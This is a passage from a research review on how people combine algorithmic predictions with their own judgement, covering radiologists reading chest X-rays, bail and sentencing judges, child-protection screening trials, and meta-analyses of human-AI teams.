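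Suppose a radiologist, unaided, puts the probability of an opacity at 20%, and the algorithm then gives 30%. Her correct posterior is the share of cases with this pair of probabilities in which the standard finds an opacity. Exact matches are too rare to calculate this share directly, so the researchers estimated it with gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees and does not require choosing a formula beforehand. Their only restriction on the shape of the estimate was that a higher probability from either source could not lower the posterior. The model also used the radiologist's identity and both her and the algorithm's assessments of the patient's other conditions. For each patient, the estimate came from a model trained on other patients.

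The method assumes that a radiologist's stated probabilities reflect all the information she shares with the algorithm. If she noticed something in the image that the algorithm also used, but her answers did not reflect it, the estimated update would be wrong. Her readings of the same X-ray might also vary randomly from one occasion to the next. To correct for this, the researchers used other radiologists' readings of the same case, which share the information but not the random variation.

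They then calculated a second update, which she would make if she treated the prediction as independent of her own reading. It compares the probability of an opacity given the prediction alone with the proportion of all patients who have one. The two updates can point in opposite directions. Suppose that 15% of all patients have an opacity, as do 26% of those for whom the algorithm predicts 30%. By itself, the prediction doubles the odds. But the algorithm might usually predict more than 30% for X-rays that this radiologist puts at 20%. A prediction of 30% is then evidence against an opacity, and the correct update might halve her odds, taking her from 20% to 11%. If she treats the prediction as independent, she doubles her odds instead and arrives at 33%.

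### The model that fitted best

Agarwal and colleagues fitted Grether's formula, which puts weight b on the prediction and d on the person's own information, to the probabilities that radiologists gave with the algorithm's help. They compared three versions. In the first, radiologists treat the prediction as independent of their own information. In the second, they allow for its dependence on their own reading of the same condition, and in the third they also allow for what they and the algorithm concluded about other conditions. The first version fitted far better, with a misfit statistic of 3.3, against 32.2 for the second and 29.3 for the third. Its estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the prediction too little weight (automation neglect) and also neglected its dependence on their own information. When the algorithm's evidence would have justified multiplying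 their odds by 10 if it were independent, they multiplied them by only about 1.8.

With these weights, the radiologist in the example raises her probability from 20% to 26%, when she should have lowered it to 11%. Underweighting makes her error smaller, but she still updates in the wrong direction. In the experiment, radiologists also raised their probabilities on average for predictions between 20% and 60%, whereas correct updating would have lowered them.

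The table divides the readings according to how the two updates compare, with changes again in percentage points of distance from the standard.

| If a radiologist treated the prediction as independent, she would | Share of readings | Observed change | Change with correct updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| move in the right direction, but no further than she should | 25.1% | −9.5 | −20.8 |
| move in the right direction, but too far | 52.4% | +3.2 | −1.0 |
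| move in the wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 | −8.5 |

Weighting each row by its share gives an observed change of about +0.2 points. With correct updating, the change would have been about −7.7 points, roughly a third of the radiologists' average distance from the standard. In the third version of the model, radiologists who gave the predictions too little weight but allowed for dependence would still have improved by more than 5 points. Neglecting dependence therefore seems to have hurt accuracy more than distrusting the predictions did.

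The figure of 7.7 is probably more than training could achieve. The calculation uses the data to estimate how each radiologist's stated probabilities relate to the experts' standard, so some of the gain may come from correcting her own probabilities, which does not involve the algorithm. The fitted model also predicts the direction of a group's change better than its size. Its predictions for the three rows are −1.8, +0.1 and +2.3. Because the rows depend on the unaided reading, some of the observed changes may again reflect variation between readings.

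Neglected dependence is the more robust of the two findings. When the researchers first adjusted radiologists' own probabilities to match how often conditions were present, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64, so the weights were nearly equal. The model with neglected dependence still fitted best by a wide margin. In a November 2025 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues used a random forest, another method based on decision trees, and reached the same conclusions. They did not register this part of the analysis in advance.

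Fear of liability, which the researchers also considered, does not seem to explain the results. It might make a radiologist willing to raise her probability after a prediction but reluctant to lower it, in which case low predictions would not have helped. But radiologists did lower their probabilities when the algorithm was confident that a condition was absent, and these were the cases in which they improved.

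The study does not settle why people neglect dependence. They may reason badly about evidence, or reason correctly from a wrong idea of how the algorithm works. In the second case, explaining the algorithm better might be enough to correct the error.

### Which radiologists gained

On the two main categories, 48% of the radiologists in the second and third designs did better with predictions. A hospital would like to know in advance who they are. Weaker radiologists seem likely to gain most, but chance can make this appear true even if it isn't. A radiologist who happens to do badly on her unaided cases looks less able than she is, so her next results will probably look like an improvement whatever help she has.

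Yu and colleagues avoided this error in a 2024 analysis in *Nature Medicine* by measuring ability and improvement on different patients. They studied 140 of the radiologists and 15 conditions. The radiologists' average error without help ranged from about 6 to 14 points, and their individual results with the predictions ranged from about 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging, previous use of AI tools and accuracy without the algorithm did not predict who gained. The radiologists who were best without predictions generally remained the best with them. The quality of the individual prediction mattered more. Radiologists tended to gain when it was close to the experts' figure and to lose when it was far off, which suggests that they could not reliably tell which predictions to doubt.

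Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed the data from all 227 radiologists and added a second trait, the gap between their average confidence and their accuracy. A radiologist who is right 90% of the time and 90% confident on average has no gap. Among radiologists with similar confidence gaps, those one standard deviation less accurate gained 0.69 percentage points more from the algorithm. Among equally accurate radiologists, those with a gap one standard deviation smaller gained 0.49 points more. Looking at accuracy alone had obscured the larger gains of less accurate radiologists, because they also tend to have larger confidence gaps.

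The evidence is tentative, although it makes sense that people who know how often they are wrong would be better at deciding when to take advice. The association with confidence loses statistical significance under two other measures of calibration, and neither association is significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists. Martin also co-wrote the earlier study whose findings this one was designed to test.

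The same analysis found that average accuracy rose from 90.1% to 90.6% when radiologists saw the algorithm's predictions. This is compatible with the main study, which found no benefit, because the two measured different things. Martin counted yes-or-no diagnoses over 15 conditions, many of them rare, whereas Agarwal and colleagues focused on two broad categories and used the full probabilities that radiologists reported. When Agarwal and colleagues pooled all the conditions for which the algorithm gave predictions, they still found no improvement in those probabilities.

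### Who should read which X-ray

If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, they should see the algorithm's prediction for every case they read, and a hospital would only have to decide which cases were worth their time. But Agarwal and colleagues observed errors that may make it better for radiologists to read some cases without the prediction. The researchers therefore calculated, for each level of the prediction, whether the algorithm alone, the radiologist alone or the radiologist with the prediction should decide.

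The calculation also depends on how bad each kind of error is. The radiologists' own recommendations imply that, at the median, a needless follow-up is about half as bad as a missed condition, which corresponds to a cutoff of 33%. The estimates vary widely, with the middle half corresponding to cutoffs between 21% and 56%. A hospital that preferred any single cutoff would therefore disagree with many of its radiologists about when to act, even if their probabilities were accurate.

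The researchers assumed that a reading costs $10 and a prediction costs nothing, then varied the cost of a missed condition. For airspace opacity, the algorithm should decide almost every case if missing one costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should take over more cases, but never more than 51%, and in most of those they should not see the prediction. If radiologists updated their beliefs correctly after seeing a prediction, they would use it in many more cases. Even then, with a missed condition costing $10,000, the algorithm alone would decide 21% of cases, because adding a radiologist would not change the decision.

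When the algorithm put the probability below 20%, seeing its prediction helped radiologists, but the algorithm alone did better still. When the algorithm was uncertain, radiologists did better without its prediction. The way of assigning cases that led to the fewest serious errors also saved $4.90 per case in radiologists' time, compared with having radiologists decide every case.

That saving holds only if the radiologist is checking the X-ray for a single condition, because the calculation treats each condition separately. A radiologist who has to look for a broken rib anyway saves little when the algorithm rules out an opacity. Radiologists might also read X-rays differently if they know that the algorithm has already dealt with the easy cases, since they can infer that a case they receive was not an easy one, even without seeing a prediction.

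Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the study, has proposed a similar division of labour with Eric Topol. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’ between AI* describes one of their models, in which AI handles some images, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest. In *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, published by the Radiological Society of North America in 2025, Rajpurkar says that no general system can yet match a senior medical resident across a broad range of tasks.

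Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, says radiologists are still worth involving when the algorithm is more accurate, because they will catch some of what it misses. In an example reported by Knowable Magazine, an AI tool finds 95% of lung nodules and radiologists find 90%. If the two missed nodules independently, only one in 200 would escape both. The experiment supports his premise, because the best combination of radiologist and algorithm outperformed the algorithm alone. But catching the algorithm's misses improves care only if radiologists correct more errors than they introduce, and in this experiment they did not.

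### Old cases, an old algorithm and little practice

The radiologists knew that the X-rays came from past patients and that nobody's health depended on their answers, so they might have taken less care than at work. Agarwal and colleagues reply that, on the two main categories, participants who had the patient's history but not the algorithm's predictions disagreed with the standard in about 19% of cases, as did the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the same images for patients' treatment. Across all the conditions the algorithm made predictions for, the comparison depends on how one treats uncertain wording in the original reports. If it counts as a negative finding, the participants' error rate was about two percentage points higher than the Stanford radiologists'.

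This reply concerns radiologists working without the algorithm, so it cannot show how they would use a prediction when a missed cancer might lead to a lawsuit. The experiments with mock jurors suggest that this risk could make radiologists follow the algorithm more often, so the weight of 0.26 may be too low for real practice.

The algorithm's age is a more serious limitation. Agarwal and colleagues call CheXpert similar to the commercial products that followed it, but AI has improved greatly since 2019. A system that is rarely uncertain would produce fewer of the intermediate predictions that did harm in this experiment, but underweighting its predictions would do more harm. The share of cases that should go to the algorithm alone would probably rise, though we can't estimate by how much from this experiment.

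CheXpert supplied only a probability, whereas newer systems can also give reasons. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an experiment in which ten readers assessed 100 chest images with advice from a language model. The researchers suggest that expertise may protect readers against persuasive but wrong explanations. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to generative AI.

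Participants also had little time to get used to the algorithm. Before starting, they read about its accuracy, looked at 50 X-rays with its predictions and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. About 60% had used AI tools for radiology before, and in a survey afterwards only 16% thought the algorithm was inaccurate, so confusion or general distrust seems unlikely to explain the results. In the second design, the effect of predictions did not change significantly over four sessions. However, participants did not find out the right answers during the experiment, so they had little chance to discover when the algorithm was reliable. Agarwal and colleagues say longer studies would be needed to measure the benefit of training and experience.

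Radiologists who use an algorithm for years do change how they respond to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, analysed hospital records on a tool that flags pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. Some still rejected half of them, while others accepted nearly all. Over the same period, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change. The falling rejection rate could mean that radiologists had learned when the tool was right, or that they had stopped questioning it because they had nearly twice as many scans to read.

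## Judges and child protection workers who can override a score

In the radiology experiment, researchers could compare every reading with the opinion of five specialists. But when a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns whether the defendant would have missed court if released. This makes it hard to say whether judges who override a risk score are using private information or making mistakes.

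### What the records leave out

Suppose a judge and an algorithm would each release 80 of the same 100 defendants, but agree on only 70 of them.

| | Judge releases | Judge detains |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm would release | 70 (8 miss court) | 10 (unknown) |
| Algorithm would detain | 10 (4 miss court) | 10 (unknown) |

Of the 80 people the judge releases, 12 miss court, or 15%. The algorithm's rate could be from 8 in 80 (10%) to 18 in 80 (22.5%), depending on how many of the 10 people it would have released but she detained would have missed court. Those 10 might not have behaved like similar people who were released, because she may have detained them for a reason that isn't in any database. Economists call this the selective labels problem.

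Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so many studies compare strict and lenient judges. Courts often assign a case to whichever judge is on duty, so both kinds of judge see similar defendants. Researchers can then use the behavior of people released by lenient judges to estimate what many of the people detained by strict judges would have done.

Even with complete records, a harsh decision could have three explanations. The judge may be willing to detain people at a lower level of risk than the algorithm's designer would, she may have misjudged the risk, or she may have noticed something missing from the algorithm's data. Training might correct a misjudgement, but it would not change her goals, and it could do harm if it taught her to ignore important information.

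### Telling a mistake from a different goal

Rambachan (2021), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, devised a test that can detect some misjudgements even when researchers don't know the judge's goals or what she saw. A judge who correctly estimates risk from the information she has releases people whose probability of missing court is below her cutoff and detains those above it. The people she releases should therefore miss court at a rate no higher than her cutoff, and those she detains would have missed it at a rate no lower. If she uses the same cutoff for two groups, the released members of one group should not miss court at a higher rate than the detained members of the other would have.

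A judge's private information cannot explain a violation. It affects which people she releases, but correct probabilities match outcomes on average, whatever information they are based on.

Suppose a strict judge releases some defendants with a history of missed court dates, and 40% of them miss court again. If she detains only defendants whose risk is above a certain cutoff, that cutoff must be at least 40%. She also releases half of all first-time defendants, and 8% of those miss court. A lenient judge releases 95% of first-time defendants, and 10% of those miss court. Even if the other 5% would all have missed court, the total would be at most 14.5 in every 100 first-time defendants. The 50 whom the strict judge releases account for 4 of these, which leaves at most 10.5 among the 50 she detains, or 21%. Her cutoff can therefore be no higher than 21%. This contradicts the minimum of 40%,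 so she must have misjudged the risk of some defendants.

The researcher has to decide beforehand which characteristics may change the cutoff. In the example, a defendant's record affects how likely the judge thinks he is to miss court, but not how much she minds if he does. If every characteristic could change the cutoff, almost any pattern of decisions could be rational. The test also needs a limit on how risky the detained defendants could have been, which here comes from the lenient judge. Without that limit, the researcher could not rule out that everyone the strict judge detained would have missed court, and that she knew it.

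Passing the test proves little, because a judge can make many mistakes without producing such a clear contradiction. A judge who fails may have misjudged the risk or may have a goal that the researcher left out, such as preventing new crimes.

### What a bail algorithm promised in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known estimate of what judges could gain from an algorithm. The researchers trained an algorithm on New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013. They could observe how defendants behaved on release only if a judge had released them, which is called the selective labels problem. They therefore started with the people whom lenient judges had released, and let the algorithm choose whom to detain from among them until it had detained as many as stricter judges did. They estimated that the algorithm could reduce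 crime, which in this study mostly meant missing court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

These figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm's ranking determines who is released. The judges never saw its predictions, so the study cannot show how they would have used them. According to Rambachan, the comparison can reveal prediction mistakes only if judges all have the same goals, those goals do not vary with defendants' characteristics, and all judges have equally good private information. Some of the simulated gain might therefore come from overruling judges' deliberate choices.

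His own test needs none of those assumptions. He applied it to individual judges in the same city and period and found that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about who would miss court. These judges underestimated the difference in risk between defendants whose records indicated very low risk and those whose records indicated very high risk. This suggests that wrong beliefs explain at least some of the gap between judges and the algorithm. Because 20% is a minimum, the remaining judges may also have misjudged risk.

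Rambachan also simulated replacing the judges who failed the test with an algorithm. Letting the algorithm decide only their safest and riskiest cases was never worse than the existing system, and it improved the worst-case value by up to 20%. When the algorithm decided all of their cases, the result depended on the weight given to detention relative to a missed court date, and for some weightings the worst-case value fell by up to 25%.

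### Sixty-two judges and their overrides

Judges in the New York studies did not have the new algorithm, so they could not override it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines a large mid-Atlantic city where bail judges did have an algorithm, using data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. A points system gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. Judges detained 12% of the people the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

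Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they asked how the 85% with the lowest risk scores would have behaved. This removes differences that come only from where judges set the cutoff. A judge who agreed with the algorithm's ranking but wanted to release more people would still match the algorithm's results.

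To estimate what detained defendants would have done, the researchers plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against her release rate. They extended the line to a hypothetical judge who releases everybody, which gave a misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants. They then repeated this for defendants below each of a series of risk scores to estimate the algorithm's results at different release rates.

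An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though the uncertainty range for that figure is roughly 42% to 97%.

The defendants whom judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. The apparent reduction is uncertain because the estimate has a standard error of one percentage point. These are also rates per person released. Releasing everyone would still increase the number who offended or missed court, from about 13 to 15 in every 100 defendants.

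A weak algorithm cannot explain these results, since judges did worse than a simple points system. When the researchers substituted a more sophisticated machine-learning model, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose to 95%. Different goals also seem unlikely to explain much, because the law allows these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and 91% still did worse when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. At least 74% of judges did worse in every subgroup of defendants the researchers examined.

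### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. To find out why, Angelova and colleagues split judges into a weaker group, who each had at least a 90% probability of being worse than the algorithm, and a stronger group made up of the rest. For defendants with similar scores and records, the two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often. Experience, politics, race, gender and legal training did not predict which group a judge was in, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

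The stronger and weaker judges seem to differ mainly in how they used private information. The researchers modeled each group's habits using only facts also available to the algorithm. Both models did slightly worse than the algorithm, by about the same amount. The stronger judges did better than their model, which suggests that they knew something useful about individual defendants. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, so whatever else they were responding to made their decisions worse.

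Weaker judges were less likely than stronger ones to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither predicts misconduct particularly well. They were more willing to release people whose files noted aggravating factors, which do predict misconduct. They also set cash bail more often, by about 10 percentage points, while the stronger judges made more use of conditions such as drug treatment. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones put less weight on race and more on mental health, addiction and money.

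The clearest example is how judges responded after hearing a case in which a defendant already on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the stronger judges' rate barely changed. Misconduct among the people released did not detectably fall.

This study is evidence of the second of the three failures, in which people combine a prediction wrongly with what else they know. These judges treated uninformative facts as evidence, whereas the radiologists mainly neglected the overlap between the algorithm's evidence and their own. But the study cannot show whether judges did better with the algorithm than they would have without it, because all of them had it. The judges also usually decided from a written report, before a hearing of less than five minutes.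 Judges who heard proper arguments from both sides might have better private information.

In a later paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct changed little. This would be expected if mistakes have worse consequences for judges who depart from the advice, though judges facing voters may simply want to look tough. Either way, closer public scrutiny made judges follow the algorithm more without making them noticeably better at using it.

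### Young defendants in Virginia

A sentencing judge may consider what a person deserves as well as how likely he is to offend again, so her goals can legitimately differ from the algorithm's objective. Virginia introduced risk scores for people convicted of certain nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep those at low risk out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but they found no detectable gain in public safety or drop in incarceration. In a 2019 version, they reported that people with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores shorter ones, and that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

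Age partly explains the disappointing results. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so being young raises the score. But Virginia's judges treated young defendants leniently, following a long tradition of seeing them as less to blame for their actions. To follow the score closely, judges would have had to punish people more severely for being young.

Suppose a judge will imprison a 20-year-old only if his risk of reoffending is above 50%, but a 45-year-old if it is above 25%. She spares a 20-year-old with a 45% risk and imprisons a 45-year-old with a 30% risk. A researcher who assumed a single cutoff would conclude that she had misjudged which of them was more likely to reoffend. Stevenson and Doleac warn that earlier studies may have overestimated judges' prediction errors for this reason. Rambachan's test can avoid the problem by letting the cutoff vary with age.

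Virginia provides the best evidence in this group of studies that judges override scores because they have goals other than preventing reoffending. The evidence is not conclusive, because a judge who underestimated how often young people reoffend would make the same choices. The overrides also may not explain why crime did not fall. Longer sentences for people with high scores reduce crime only if prison prevents more offences by them than by others, and a prediction of reoffending does not show that. Crime might have fallen little even if judges had closely followed an accurate score.

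### One judge in Wisconsin

Unlike the mid-Atlantic study, a randomized trial can show what a score adds to a judge's decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai, Jiang and colleagues randomly varied whether a judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used set of scores based on age and criminal history. Their *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023) covers 1,891 cases. Seeing the scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. Some results suggested that the judge became less harsh towards women and stricter with men whom the scores classed as risky.

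*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used the trial to compare the judge alone, the judge with the scores, and the scores alone. It counted two kinds of error: releasing somebody without cash bail who then offended or missed court, and requiring cash bail from somebody who would have done neither without it. Nobody can observe the second kind directly.

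Randomization gets round this problem. Suppose 80 in every 100 defendants would behave well if released without cash bail. Nobody knows the real figure, but because cases were assigned at random, it should be about the same in both groups. If the judge releases 60 of these well-behaved defendants without seeing the scores and 63 after seeing them, unnecessary cash bail must have fallen by 3 in 100, whatever the true total. The researchers can therefore measure the difference between the judge's error rates with and without the scores, even though they cannot measure either rate. This method does not work fully for the algorithm alone, because it would have released some people from whom the judge required cash bail. For that comparison, the researchers calculated upper and lower limits on the difference.

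The scores did not detectably improve the judge's decisions. Following the algorithm alone would generally have led to worse decisions than the judge made, with or without the scores. It would also have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often, particularly on non-white defendants.

This result need not contradict the mid-Atlantic one, because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues gave the algorithm the same release rate as each judge and tested only how well it ranked defendants. The Wisconsin analysis tested the algorithm's recommendations as issued, including its cutoff. An algorithm can rank people well and still recommend cash bail too often. The trial also involved only one judge, who may have been one of the better judges.

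A weak algorithm is at least as good an explanation for the Wisconsin result as any failure by the judge. The scores summarised facts already in the file, so there may have been little to gain from using them. The trial cannot show whether the judge ignored useful scores or correctly saw that they added nothing.

### Departures from the score in Allegheny County

Child protection workers' private information is easier to identify, because a caller has just described to them what is happening to a child. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, analysed four years of screening decisions in Allegheny County and interviewed the workers. If the algorithm had decided alone, the share of children investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black than for white children. With workers deciding, the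 gap was 9 points. Workers said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for what the algorithm could not take into account.

A smaller racial gap does not necessarily mean that workers made better decisions. They may have corrected scores that overstated the danger to Black children, or they may have wanted a smaller gap for its own sake. The records are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because the agency knows much less about children it did not investigate.

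Another explanation lies in what the algorithm was built to predict. According to a 2024 research summary from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the first version predicted both removal from home and further reports to the hotline. The county later dropped the prediction of further reports because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. A worker who overrode such a score may have correctly judged the danger to the child even if another report followed, as the algorithm predicted.

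For a time, a software fault caused a tool used by child protection hotline workers to display some miscalculated scores. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, so the workers must have been relying on something besides that number. This is good evidence that workers base some overrides on information that only they have, though it does not show that children were safer as a result.

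### A randomized trial in Colorado

The best evidence about children's safety comes from a trial that Grimon and Mills ran in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022 (*Better Together?*, 2025). Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random half of families, they could see a score from 1 to 20 based on each child's predicted chance of entering foster care within two years. The trial covered 4,681 children, and the teams recorded the score in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

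The score drew mainly on a family's past contact with the agency, which workers could already look up. It did not use the new allegation. Workers therefore knew what information the algorithm lacked, and they heard the full allegation before they saw the score.

Grimon and Mills followed the children through statewide hospital records, which the agency's decisions could not distort as they distort its own files. Children whose teams had the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations. The evidence for both results is modest, with p-values of 0.07 for injury admissions and 0.046 for the index. The researchers had registered the six measures in advance, but not the way they combined them. They also left out 544 children included in an earlier draft, after finding that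 the teams handling those cases had not used the tool.

The benefit came from choosing differently among children with similar scores, not from following the scores. Teams investigated about 30% of reports, and whether or not they could see the score, they were no more likely to investigate children with high scores than children with low ones. Randomization made children equally at risk in the groups with and without visible scores, so a team that chooses better will leave safer children uninvestigated. Among uninvestigated children, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had the score. Investigators also found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when the team did not have the score.

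Grimon and Mills think that with the score, workers no longer had to piece together a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed. Notes from the meetings fit this account. Teams with the score were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and also to use words that placed events in time, such as "new" or "prior". Meetings did not become noticeably shorter. Nearly all the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

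If that is right, the third condition helped the designer in this trial. A prediction can lead people to gather less information, but here it seems to have shifted their effort from facts the algorithm had already summarised to facts it lacked. The trial cannot rule out the simpler explanation that seeing any number reminded teams to think about the family's past. Workers may also have considered which children an investigation would help, rather than which were at greatest risk. Many children with high scores had been investigated recently, and another visit might not have helped them much.

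The law did not allow a test of the algorithm without workers, so Grimon and Mills simulated investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. They favored the algorithm by assuming that no child would have been worse off for missing an investigation that workers had ordered. Under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, workers with the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial therefore gives reasonable evidence of augmentation but only suggestive evidence of complementarity. The simulated rule would also have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers investigated on their own, which resembles the pattern in Allegheny County.

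The algorithm's narrow scope may have been an advantage. It was moderately accurate, scoring 0.76 on the measure on which the radiology algorithm scored 0.85. A more accurate tool that also analysed the allegation would have overlapped more with what the workers knew.

Workers elsewhere have followed a score more directly. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. When supervisors had the score, children at the highest predicted risk were more likely to receive services or enter foster care, and little changed for the others. Reports of further maltreatment fell, and racial disparities did not detectably widen. Some of the fall may have come from the foster placements themselves, because a child who has left home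 can no longer be reported as maltreated there.

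## What the wider body of trials shows

In one experiment, an accurate algorithm did not help the average radiologist, while a cruder one seems to have helped Colorado caseworkers protect children. Researchers have pooled hundreds of experiments to find out which result is more typical.

### The average across experiments

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 qualified, with 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision.

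The experiments measured performance in different units, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If assisted people average 75%, unassisted people average 70% and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, g is about 0.5.

Assisted people outperformed people alone, with a g of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person did better than about 74% of unassisted people. To test for complementarity, Vaccaro and colleagues compared assisted people with either people alone or AI alone, whichever had done better in the same experiment. Assisted people did worse in this comparison, with a g of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). The comparison is slightly too strict when people and AI are about equally good, because the one that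 scores higher has probably had some luck. Luck matters much less when one is far ahead.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people did, the combination outperformed both, with a g of 0.46. Where the AI did, people with its help fell short of it by a g of 0.54, although they improved a good deal on their own performance. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy for different tasks. With the AI's help, people's accuracy rose from 55% to 69% at spotting fake hotel reviews and from 81% to 90% at classifying birds.

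Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Underweighting the AI's advice could produce part of the same pattern, since people who mostly keep their own answers lose little when those answers are better. But it can't explain the whole gain in the bird task, because people had to recognise many of their own mistakes to get from 81% to 90% with a weaker adviser.

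The type of task mattered too. The combination fell short by 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options, as courts and hospitals mostly do. It did better by 0.19 when people created something, such as a text or an image, but this figure is based on 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its advice made no detectable difference.

*AutoAnalysis*, by the same three researchers, repeats the analysis for generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. AI agents find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis, and the results were similar. People working with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure is based on only 54 experiments, because most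 researchers still don't test the AI by itself. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces that shortfall to 0.20.

In both analyses, smaller studies reported larger gains over people working alone, possibly because small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. Neither analysis showed a clear sign of this when assisted people were compared with the better performer, whether that was the person or the algorithm alone. The benefit of assistance is therefore more likely to be exaggerated than the shortfall against the better performer. Results also vary so much between experiments that the averages poorly predict the result at any particular hospital or agency.

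A narrower review, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that clinicians using a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone. It describes the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

### Accurate advice that changed little

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Five specialists had rated each drug for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). Clinicians scored 0.357 on average without machine-learning recommendations and 0.356 with them. They would have scored 0.667 by always following the recommendations.

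The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real algorithm, and made one in three wrong to measure the effect of errors. Good advice raised the average score only to 0.384, a gain that could be due to chance, while bad advice lowered it to 0.299. The score fell furthest, to 0.262, when bad advice came with a list of the facts about the patient that had supposedly led to it. Clinicians who said they knew machine learning extremely well chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who said they knew nothing about it, but the first group said they found the advice more useful.

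A headline accuracy figure can hide how little an algorithm offers. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw a fact check written by ChatGPT 3.5, which correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines. It was much worse with the true ones:

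| ChatGPT's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false headlines they believe. ChatGPT's checks lowered discernment by 4.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance, while checks written by people raised it by 18 points. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT labeled false fell by almost 13 points, and belief in the two false headlines it labeled uncertain rose by 9. Participants were therefore paying attention to the checks, and ChatGPT's mistakes misled them.

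In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference of 2 points with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

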